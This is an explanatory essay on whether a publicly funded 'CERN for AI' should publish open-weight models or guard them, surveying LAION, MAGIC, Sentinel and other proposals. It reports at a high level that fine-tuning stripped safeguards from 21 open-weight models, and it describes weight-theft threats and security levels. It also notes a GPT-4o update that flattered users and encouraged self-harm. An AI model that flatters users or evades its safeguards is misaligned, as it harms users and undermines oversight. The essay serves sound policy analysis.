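# Should a publicly funded "CERN for AI" build open models or secured closed ones?

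## What a "CERN for AI" would be, and what open and closed mean

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed large laboratory for artificial intelligence research that governments, usually several together, would fund. It is named after CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have asked for such a laboratory since 2017, largely because the computing power behind the most capable AI systems costs more than a university, and perhaps a small country, can afford. They agree much less about what the laboratory should do with the models it trains. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI training data, petitioned in 2023 for a public facility whose models anyone could download. Others want to keep the models inside a guarded building under international supervision.

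Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 under a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). According to the London think tank Chatham House, they wanted to do physics on a scale beyond any one country's means. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers, for example, spent a decade designing and building CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council whatever it pays.

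People in the AI debate quote two rules from Article II of the CERN Convention. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Under its present open science policy, CERN makes all its scientific publications public immediately, for anyone to reuse. The duty to publish does not cover the colliders, which invited researchers use on site under the authority of the Director-General. The treaty also does not oblige a member state to share information if the state thinks that doing so would harm its security.

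Both camps can claim CERN as a precedent. Supporters of open models point to its publication rule. *We can prevent AI disaster* also cites CERN as a precedent for MAGIC, a proposed single, guarded AI laboratory, although MAGIC would share a breakthrough only after someone had shown it to be safe.

CERN's example is of limited help in settling this because its research results are separate from its instruments. Anyone can read the papers on the Higgs boson, but producing one takes a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. A trained AI model is both the result of the research and the instrument that does the work, and it fits in a computer file. "Publish the results" could therefore mean publishing papers about the model or publishing the model itself, and the treaty's drafters in 1953 had no reason to choose between them. The closest case in CERN's own history is probably the World Wide Web, software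 developed there that CERN put in the public domain in 1993. That precedent supports the open side, although nobody expected a web browser to help someone build a weapon.

### Where the phrase came from

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first floating the idea in public, at the 2017 AI for Good summit in that city. That July, Marcus argued for it in a New York Times essay, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He had worked in universities and at a start-up that Uber bought, and thought neither kind of lab was suited to building a machine that truly reads. Such a machine has to parse sentences, connect them with background knowledge and work out what the writer left unsaid, and each of these tasks could occupy a university lab for a lifetime. Companies had the resources but used them for narrow problems such as where to place advertisements.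 Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, which would make AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few".

Marcus admired CERN for sharing its results with the world, but he doesn't quite take a position on releasing models, because he never discusses who should hold a finished system. He spends much of the essay arguing that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was missing something basic. He hoped the project would produce a scientific advance, which is easier to share and less dangerous than a working machine.

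By 2023 Marcus was more worried about harm than about stalled progress. In April he and Anka Reuel, an AI governance researcher, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. That October, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, Marcus quoted their plan for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, supported by governments, companies and universities, that would look for both governance and technical solutions. In the same post he backed "a CERN for AI safety", arguing that some problems are too complex for single labs and too unprofitable for large companies, and that the companies' safety work had so far achieved little. He did not propose a rule about releasing models for either idea in that post.

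European researchers had taken up the idea in 2018. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, planned a network of research centres around a central hub with "Google-scale", CERN-like infrastructure. Scientists from the member laboratories would work together at the hub for a time, much as physicists do at CERN in Geneva. Holger Hoos, one of the founders, told Times Higher Education that the group really liked the phrase "critical mass". On its *CERN for AI* page, CLAIRE asks for publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, together with research and "pre-competitive development", meaning work done before companies start competing over products. CLAIRE does not say there what should happen to the models.

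The press was mostly responsible for linking ELLIS, the other plan of that year, to CERN. In an open letter of 24 April, machine learning researchers complained that Europe was not keeping up and that many of the top labs and doctoral programmes were in North America (ELLIS, 2018). The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared their reasons with those for founding CERN, which was also meant to stop a drain of scientists to the United States. But ELLIS (2020) named the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and the Vector Institute in Toronto as its models instead. When ELLIS formally launched in December 2018, it planned a research network, a Europe-wide PhD programme and a focal point for work with industry (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), none of which needs a rule about who may download an AI model.

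It would be unfair to fault the plans for this, because whether to release AI models became a widely reported dispute only in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

People have since stretched the phrase to cover very different projects. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it, according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The catalogue reportedly lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to make Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. The commenter drafted this second-hand summary with the AI model Claude, so the categories may not be exact.

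People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would take over all frontier training runs, with an inspecting agency supervising how it shares the models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has likened a planned European AI research council to CERN. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues acknowledge in *CERN for AI* that such an institution "could take many forms". Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues that a European CERN for AI would be a founding constitutional act, made by building infrastructure instead of writing a text. CLAIRE keeps a list of uses of the phrase, which includes a critical letter to the Financial Times headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric".

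### What the laboratory would be for

Sorting the proposals by the work the laboratory would do is more useful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four technical objectives, and the choice between open and closed models raises different issues under each.

The laboratory could simply supply computing power to any large AI research project. Visiting teams would bring their own projects, as astronomers do at a shared telescope. Whether a model was open or closed would depend on those teams and on any conditions attached to their computing time.

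A CERN for AI could work on applications that benefit the public, such as clean energy or medical research. Most of its models would then be specialised, and publishing them would often be uncontroversial. But Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models have dangerous capabilities even though they take little computing power to build.

A laboratory for AI safety would study how to understand and control the behaviour of AI systems, and might never own a powerful model. Chatham House expects such a laboratory to depend on companies for privileged access to their systems. It also reports a worry that some kinds of tests may require a copy of the model, which could then spread before anyone had tested it adequately. That is a real security problem, but the models would belong to the companies.

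The remaining objective is to train frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The release question is sharpest here because the laboratory itself would make the model that people want to publish or secure. Taxpayers would have paid for the model, which is a reason to release it to them. But it might also do things that no downloadable model could yet do, in which case publishing it would give everyone new abilities, including harmful ones. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. An old model may add almost none, but there is less to compare a new frontier model with, so the laboratory would have less evidence for its decision.

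### Weights and the degrees of openness

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, to improve the predictions.

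Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips, such as GPUs, which are called accelerators but are unrelated to CERN's particle accelerators. Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 10^25 of them. A trained model is far easier to copy than to train. One with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

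Anyone who has that file can run the model, given enough accelerators, and can also change it. Further training on a small set of examples, called fine-tuning, can teach a model a hospital's terminology. It can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model, and the developer can't see or stop this on someone else's computer.

"Open" and "closed" are therefore shorthand for a range of arrangements.

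| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What they can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open source | Weights, training code and training data, with a licence to use, study, change and share them | Run and alter the model, or repeat the training if they can afford it | No |
| Open weights | The weights, sometimes with restrictions in the licence | Run and alter the model on their own machines | No |
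| Licensed transfer | Weights, for approved organisations only | Run or adapt the model, and offer it to others as a service | Only if no copy has leaked |
| Hosted access | Answers from a service that the operator runs | Send requests, within the operator's rules | Yes |
| Internal use only | Perhaps papers about the research | Read them | There is nothing to take back |

People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Weights alone let scientists experiment on a model, but without the training data they can't check what it learned from or rebuild it. A secured model is one whose weights stay inside a guarded facility. It can be kept for internal use or offered through hosted access, which can reach millions of users.

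Licensed transfer is neither clearly open nor clearly closed. Sastry and colleagues suggest it as one way for an international laboratory to share its work. Approved companies or public agencies in each participating country would get the weights, adapt them and serve users at home. They call the secure transfer of weights an extremely challenging problem, since every recipient would need very strong protection against theft. If the weights were stolen from even one recipient, they could be released publicly.

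They also suggest offering hosted access to customers across the participating countries, and publishing a model's weights once the risks look low enough, perhaps after better models have overtaken it. A laboratory could combine the options in a staged release, a rule that bases how widely it shares each model on that model's measured risk. The same model might then start as internal only and later become free to download.

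### Four choices that people run together

A government setting up a CERN for AI can make at least four decisions separately: who pays for the laboratory, who governs it, who may use its models, and who holds the weights. People arguing about the project often conflate these decisions by using "public" and "open" interchangeably.

CERN already separates funding from voting power, since a rich member state pays far more than a poor one but has the same single vote. It also separates use from possession, because visiting physicists run experiments on a collider that stays at CERN.

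A publicly funded AI laboratory could be open or closed. Governments could pay for a model and let every resident use it free through a website while keeping the weights secured. An international council could vote to release everything or nothing. Several private companies have published model weights without public money or control. Public funding may strengthen the claim that people should benefit from a model, but it does not settle whether they need the weights themselves or only access to the model through a service.

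The four decisions also differ in how easy they are to reverse. A government can renegotiate a budget or amend a treaty, though slowly, and an operator can cut off a user of a hosted service within minutes. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, nobody can get them back.

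## The case for a public facility that releases its models

The best-known plan for an open CERN for AI is LAION's *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 29 March 2023). It called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and any other willing country to pay for a shared supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 accelerators. Machine learning and supercomputing specialists would run the centre, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. Researchers would use it to work on GPT-4-class models and release them as open source. The researchers would also get the training data, which most companies withhold even when they publish a model's weights.

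In Smith's *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (2023), an interview for the news site Sifted, LAION's founder Christoph Schuhmann estimated that such a machine would cost $1bn to $5bn. For 100,000 accelerators, that is $10,000 to $50,000 each, including the building, network and cooling, so the low end looks optimistic. Schuhmann wanted politicians and scientists to elect a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. The board would decide quickly who could use the machine, and users would have to pass "basic security checks".

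The petition had 3,627 signatures when collection ended on 28 June 2023. It's unclear whether LAION delivered it. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the campaign page, gives 1 June 2023 as the submission date, but also states that the petitioner did not submit it and marks the last stage as failed. LAION had more support than the signatures suggest. A month after launching the petition, it sent the European Parliament an open letter, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), which also asked for public supercomputers. ELLIS and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, supported that letter.

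### Safety laboratories with security levels

Schuhmann and colleagues also want the facility to have AI safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those used in biology. Leading experts would do high-risk work there, under rules set by democratic institutions, and design countermeasures against dangerous developments.

This is hard to reconcile with a promise to release everything. Biologists who work on a dangerous virus publish papers about it, but they don't send samples to everyone who asks. If the comparison holds, the facility would have to keep some AI models in-house too. The petitioners promise that the results of safety research will be open to society. They don't specify whether a high-risk model counts as a result, who would assign it a security level, or what would have to happen before the facility could release it.

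The most consistent reading is probably that the facility would release models by default and withhold a few. This fits LAION's letter to the Parliament, in which the group asked for rules in proportion to risk and for computing facilities where researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

### Four arguments for releasing the models

The petitioners mainly complained that universities, public agencies and nations were coming to depend on a few large companies with little public accountability. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) describes their remedy as democratic both because elected institutions would oversee the development of AI and because open release would give people the technology itself.

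Events in 2026 made the complaint more pressing. In June the US government suspended access to the most capable models of Anthropic, an American developer, on national security grounds, and OpenAI agreed to hold back its latest release, according to ENS-PSL's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). The controls lasted only weeks, but in September Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for that model.

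A publicly owned model would solve much of this problem even if nobody could download it, because Europeans could use a service hosted in Europe without needing Washington's permission. Releasing the weights would also protect users if the public operator changed its mind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it a real benefit of open weights that providers can't alter or discontinue a model someone is already running. This protection matters most to small member states and countries outside the project, which would have the least influence over the operator.

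The petitioners also argue that open models are safer because more people can look for faults in them. Researchers with hosted access can see how a model answers, but some research on its internal workings requires the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A secured laboratory could invite researchers in to do the same work, but it would then decide who examines its models.

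Training data is harder to get than weights, and a public laboratory can release it more easily because it has fewer trade secrets to protect. Some recent European projects have published their training data. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026 with its weights, code and most of its training data (KIberblick, *Prelude 9B*, 2026). Another example is Soofi S, a German-language model with funding from an initiative of twelve EU member states (heise, *Soofi*). Soofi S was trained on up to 1,024 graphics processors (Ermisch, *AI made in Germany*, 2026), about a hundredth of the number LAION wanted, so it is weak evidence about whether governments would publish a frontier model.

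The petitioners argue that small firms would gain too, because they could fine-tune a model for their own work and keep control of the weights and the data. A hospital could adapt one without sending patient records to anybody. This seems to be the clearest practical advantage over hosted access, although it shrinks as models grow. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI. A ten-person firm would more likely rent such a model from a hosting company, and its main benefit from openness would be a choice of hosts.

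The remaining argument, about secrecy, responds to an open letter that had called for a moratorium on AI research shortly before the petition. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that a slowdown would let companies and states advance "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to check their work. Schuhmann told Smith that companies like OpenAI would continue their research even if they couldn't release a new model.

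That may well be true, but it's an argument for public research, which a secured public laboratory would also do. Publishing the weights might even help the secretive developers, who could take whatever the public laboratory made and give nothing back.

### Why build a model when others give theirs away

Companies now publish capable open-weight models for free, so taxpayers may wonder why they should pay for another. Christian Cyron, a materials scientist at the German research centre Hereon, and Jenia Jitsev, a co-founder of LAION who leads an AI laboratory at the Jülich research centre, answered this question in 2026 in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. They accept that using American and Chinese open weights is legitimate and important, but they worry that future models may not be open, because developers decide with each release whether to publish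 the weights and governments can intervene.

Copies already downloaded would keep working. But Cyron and Jitsev see no evidence so far that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation, so Europe would fall behind if it were cut off. Such a cutoff is plausible. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had discussed restricting overseas access to Chinese companies' most advanced models, including the open ones, according to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software company Kilo. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

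Cyron and Jitsev also argue that outsiders can learn too little from a model's weights. A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out from the weights. They expect frontier models to be deeply embedded in business and public administration by the 2030s, and they think only people who have built such models can understand them in enough detail to assess the risks properly. Publishing the data and methods would presumably give outsiders a good part of that understanding, but the leading developers don't publish them.

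These are good reasons to build a model, but weaker reasons to publish it. If Europe trained a frontier model and kept it closed, it would still be safe from a foreign cut-off and would still know how the model was made. Cyron and Jitsev even list the ability to withhold a model for as long as its developers wish as an advantage of being first, which is odd in an argument for open models. The case for release has to rest on the benefits to people outside the laboratory. A poorer country would depend on a closed European facility much as Europe now depends on Anthropic.

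### Public AI and the cost of running a model

Someone still has to run a model after its release. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Public AI movement, which wants public institutions to run AI models as well as pay for them. The paper calls weights on their own "inert". Ordinary software costs almost nothing to use once written, but a large model needs accelerators for every answer. It also needs further training, tools and a usable interface, which companies often keep private even when they publish the weights.

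Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be excluded. Model weights published online come close to this, but the computing power needed to run them doesn't. Tan and colleagues compare the result to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything.

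Download figures support them up to a point. In late May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month from the main hosting site. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, had 900,000 monthly downloads, and OLMo 2, which is more fully open than Llama, had 29,000. It's hard to tell how much of Llama's lead was due to quality and how much to Meta's fame, but complete openness clearly did not bring users by itself.

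Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for running and improving models as well as for training them. They also want everyone to be able to build on competitive models, accountable institutions to host them, and private companies to make commitments on openness and safety. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* sets out the European version of the idea, which treats AI as "public digital infrastructure".

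One objection is that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that hosts and licensors can change their terms or withdraw. They take seriously the worry that a public body would be slow and that special interests would capture it, and they answer with successes such as GPS, the Hubble telescope and CERN. That answer is less convincing, because a list of successes doesn't show how often public technology projects fail. They also acknowledge that companies like Meta would profit if taxpayers covered the cost of running models.

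If most people would use the public service and never download a model, the choice between open and secured models matters less to them. Access to the weights still matters to researchers who want to look inside the model and to firms with confidential data.

### The American research resource

The United States already has a public scheme that does not settle whether models should be released. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA (GovExec, 2026). It connects researchers with computing power, data and models that public agencies and companies supply. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners.

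The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into permanent infrastructure. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre that will coordinate the suppliers, run a national portal and train users. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre. NAIRR's legal footing is less secure. MeriTalk reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

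NAIRR has no single policy on releasing models. This works because it supports eight hundred small, separate projects and has no flagship model of its own, so one team can publish its weights while another works with a company's closed model. NAIRR is therefore a poor precedent for LAION's plan. Its projects don't together produce a frontier model, and a facility that trained one would need a policy on releasing it.

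### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to LAION's plan is that a published model cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

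Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a laboratory can always publish the model later. Until it does, researchers and firms have to go without it.

The developer of an open model also loses the usual means of preventing misuse. Companies that host their models can watch for abuse, close accounts and run separate filters that block dangerous requests. Someone with their own copy of the weights can leave the filters out. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, and fine-tuning can remove them.

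In August 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, reported that it could defeat these trained-in safeguards in every model it tested, a group of 21 of the most popular open-weight language models (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). Casper and colleagues found that in earlier research, developers often reported that their new defences held up well, but the defences failed much sooner when other researchers attacked them.

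Most users will never try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many lack the skill or the incentive, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But one capable group is enough, since Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download.

A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this can make a model considerably harder to retrain for harm, at least when developers filter out whole areas of science. Filtering helps less with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that was not trained on a subject can still use a document that someone gives it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues doubt that filtering gives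 much lasting protection. In their experiments, reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), its apparent advantage could disappear after a change that took little effort and left the model's behaviour the same. Filtering is therefore not yet a guarantee, but a public laboratory would be well placed to try it, since the laboratory controls its own data and could publish the method for others to test.

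Schuhmann, who supports release, compared AI to a "magic wand" that most people would use for good, and pointed out that computer viruses haven't overwhelmed the internet because most users want to keep it safe. This argument holds when many careful people can undo the damage done by a few, as they often can with software. It is less reassuring about biological weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

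Schuhmann also asked whether a 0.001% chance of disaster would justify holding back an AI that could cure cancer within five years. The example only weakly supports publishing the weights, because doctors could use that AI through a hosted service. He would need to show a benefit that hosted access can't provide.

Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for weaknesses and respond to attacks, without waiting for a distant company. They write that whether this lowers the overall risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. They also find no substantial evidence that open release makes humans more likely to lose control of an AI system, so the objection to open release is mostly limited to misuse and accidents. Releasing a model also adds little risk if equally capable models are already available.

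Z.AI has a commercial interest in open models, but it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider hosted access, and released the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. LAION's safety laboratories could do the same for a public facility, but they would need a rule for what happens to a model that fails its evaluations.

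## The case for a public facility that guards its models

Supporters of a guarded facility worry most about models that may be too dangerous to release. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth described one answer, "the Island", in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Researchers trying to build AI far more capable than people would work inside a highly secure enclosure, with computers cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw such attempts everywhere else. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe.

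Hogarth and LAION both cited CERN as a precedent, but for different reasons. Hogarth saw it as evidence that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research by handing it to an intergovernmental body. The comparison is slightly inexact, since particle physics never had much of a profit motive.

### Who trains, who holds the weights and who benefits

Most of the other plans would guard models without banning anyone else's. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel, which other countries could later join. Sentinel would study the most capable models and avoid pushing capabilities further until safety had improved. Companies would give it their code and other details, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The report treats high information security as a condition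 of success, both to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain systems that might be dangerous in themselves. It also advises against funding Sentinel at all if it would be too small to matter globally. For comparison, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had been spending about £1 billion a year.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two relevant institutions. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy cutting-edge AI and supply it to countries that commercial developers neglect, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, would gather leading researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. These researchers would mostly study company-owned models.

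Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage both contributed to that paper and later published their own plans. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but not run by them. The laboratories would exist only to build safe AI systems that could defend people against "rogue" ones, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. They would share their advances with each other but keep much of the work from the public, because an attacker who could read about a defence could design around it.

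*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a late 2024 post by former OpenAI employee Brundage, proposes merging the leading companies' efforts into a single civilian project. Its members would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then pool their resources to scale AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the results around the world. Brundage wants the organisation to be open, though its weights would be secret. Outsiders should know, for example, who can change the model's behaviour, and staff should be able to expose false claims by their leaders.

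| Design | Who may train advanced models | Who holds the weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's Island | Only the Island | The Island | Customers, once a system is provably safe |
| Sentinel | Companies, as now | Mostly the companies | Regulators and the public, through testing and advice |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative and companies | The Collaborative or its suppliers | Member countries, especially neglected ones |
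| AI Safety Project | Companies, as now | Mostly the companies | Everyone, through published safety findings |
| Bengio's network | The network and regulated companies | Each laboratory | Everyone, through defences and safe applications |
| Brundage's project | Eventually the project, at the frontier | The project, until it judges sharing safe | Everyone, through several levels of access |
| MAGIC | Only MAGIC, above a computing limit | MAGIC | Member states |

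Sentinel and the AI Safety Project could therefore manage without a rule for releasing frontier models, but the other plans would need one.

### MAGIC and its computing limit

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution similar to the Island. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. The proposal would give the consortium a monopoly on training advanced models and ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

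*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper written for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, adds a second, lower limit. To train a model between the two limits, a company would first have to convince a regulator that the model was safe. Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to produce that kind of evidence, so training between the limits might in effect be banned too, at least for now.

MAGIC's own computers would be isolated from the internet. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would see only part of the work. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not take a similar job after leaving. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before moving slowly to stronger ones. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

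Member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first of these to be scientific results from specialised systems, such as new medical treatments, which MAGIC would check for safety before release. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that people could control, members would share the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether members would receive those systems' weights or only have remote access.

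Miotti also wants an emergency "kill switch" with regular drills in which officials might withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. The switch would only work on hosted models.

The computing limit would rule out LAION's plan. Suppose each of LAION's 100,000 accelerators can perform 10^15 operations per second, and that a training run achieves 40% of that in practice. Together they would perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

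At that rate, LAION's facility would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours. Training a GPT-4-class model would take roughly three days and about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. The facility was meant to train such models, so a country could not carry out both plans. It could at most keep the machine for running models and training small ones, or hand it over to MAGIC.

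The limit would affect much smaller machines too. The German project Soofi S used at most 1,024 accelerators, and on the same assumptions that many would reach the limit in about four weeks.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard drops about tenfold every two years, partly because algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC would need to keep lowering the limit, and that doing so might eventually stop working if advanced models became small and cheap enough to build. They leave aside the major question of whether governments could be persuaded to agree to any of this.

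### What it takes to guard the weights

A guarded facility has to stop people from stealing the file that contains its model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent such theft and defined five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an opportunity, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states. Level 5 is meant for cases where such a state makes the theft a top priority, and a facility holding the world's most capable model should probably expect this.

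RAND's report describes 38 distinct types of attack, by the count of the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and watching for disloyal staff. RAND thought developers could do most of this within about a year.

Level 5 is much harder. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were only around levels 2 and 3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in May 2026, defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" an attack by the most capable attackers, which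 falls short of a guarantee.

RAND suggests, among other measures, physically limiting how much data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only connection to the outside carries 10 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about three years. The same connection could carry only around 2,000 words of answers per second, which is enough for a group of researchers but far too little for a public service with millions of users. So a public facility would have to compromise between offering everyone hosted access and reaching the highest level of security.

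Guarding the weights doesn't protect the ideas behind them either. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. This is why Brundage wants to test whether the project could divide its technical secrets among different teams, so that one defector could not take them all.

An international staff makes all of this harder. A national laboratory can use its own government's vetting system, but a multinational one would depend on many governments, including some whose spies might want the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project with the British delegation, gave details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

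They accept that including more countries may weaken security, and they suggest letting many countries join the ban while only a carefully selected group does the most advanced research. That seems sensible, but the institution would be very different from CERN, because most members would be promising not to build advanced AI in return for a share of what the selected group built.

### Sharing the benefits without spreading the danger

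Ho and colleagues identify a dilemma for their Frontier AI Collaborative. Its purpose is to give many countries access to powerful AI, but it might be unable to do this without spreading dangerous technology. The most capable models are general-purpose, so a model that helps a hospital find security holes in its software can also help an attacker find them. Ho and colleagues expect the systems that are best at defending against dangerous AI to be exceptionally prone to misuse.

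Hosted access reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because outsiders can sometimes train an imitation from a model's answers. Ho and colleagues would also consider excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only states that accept common rules. Each exclusion makes the Collaborative safer but less useful for sharing AI with the world.

Brundage proposes sharing different things with different people. The project could use its best model on problems such as disease and give outsiders limited remote access to it. Weaker versions could come with fewer restrictions, and some could run in secure data centres abroad. The project might also publish the weights of weaker models, and perhaps eventually those of the strongest. Brundage's plan is therefore closer to LAION's than the word "secured" suggests, although the strongest models' weights might not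 be published for a long time. The Centre for Future Generations also proposes tiers of security.

Poorer countries may need other things more than access. Ho and colleagues note that many would also need infrastructure, training and local businesses able to use the technology, and are unsure whether the Collaborative would help more than other development programmes.

### A national project or an international one

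A single government could build a guarded facility too. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Such a laboratory could have the same fences and isolated computers as MAGIC, but one country would control it and decide who benefited.

American policy since then has invoked the Manhattan Project but has not created a state laboratory for AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to develop open-weight models. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and compared it with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's task is to use the Energy Department's data and supercomputers for scientific discovery. The government's restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 controlled access to a private company's work.

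A national project would have simpler vetting and a clearer chain of command, but it would not necessarily be secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, found severe security weaknesses in American AI that would need fixing with or without a national project. For example, the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components.

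Bengio argues for involving several countries because if a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy, everyone else would be in danger. If several countries had comparable laboratories, the others could maintain a balance of power.

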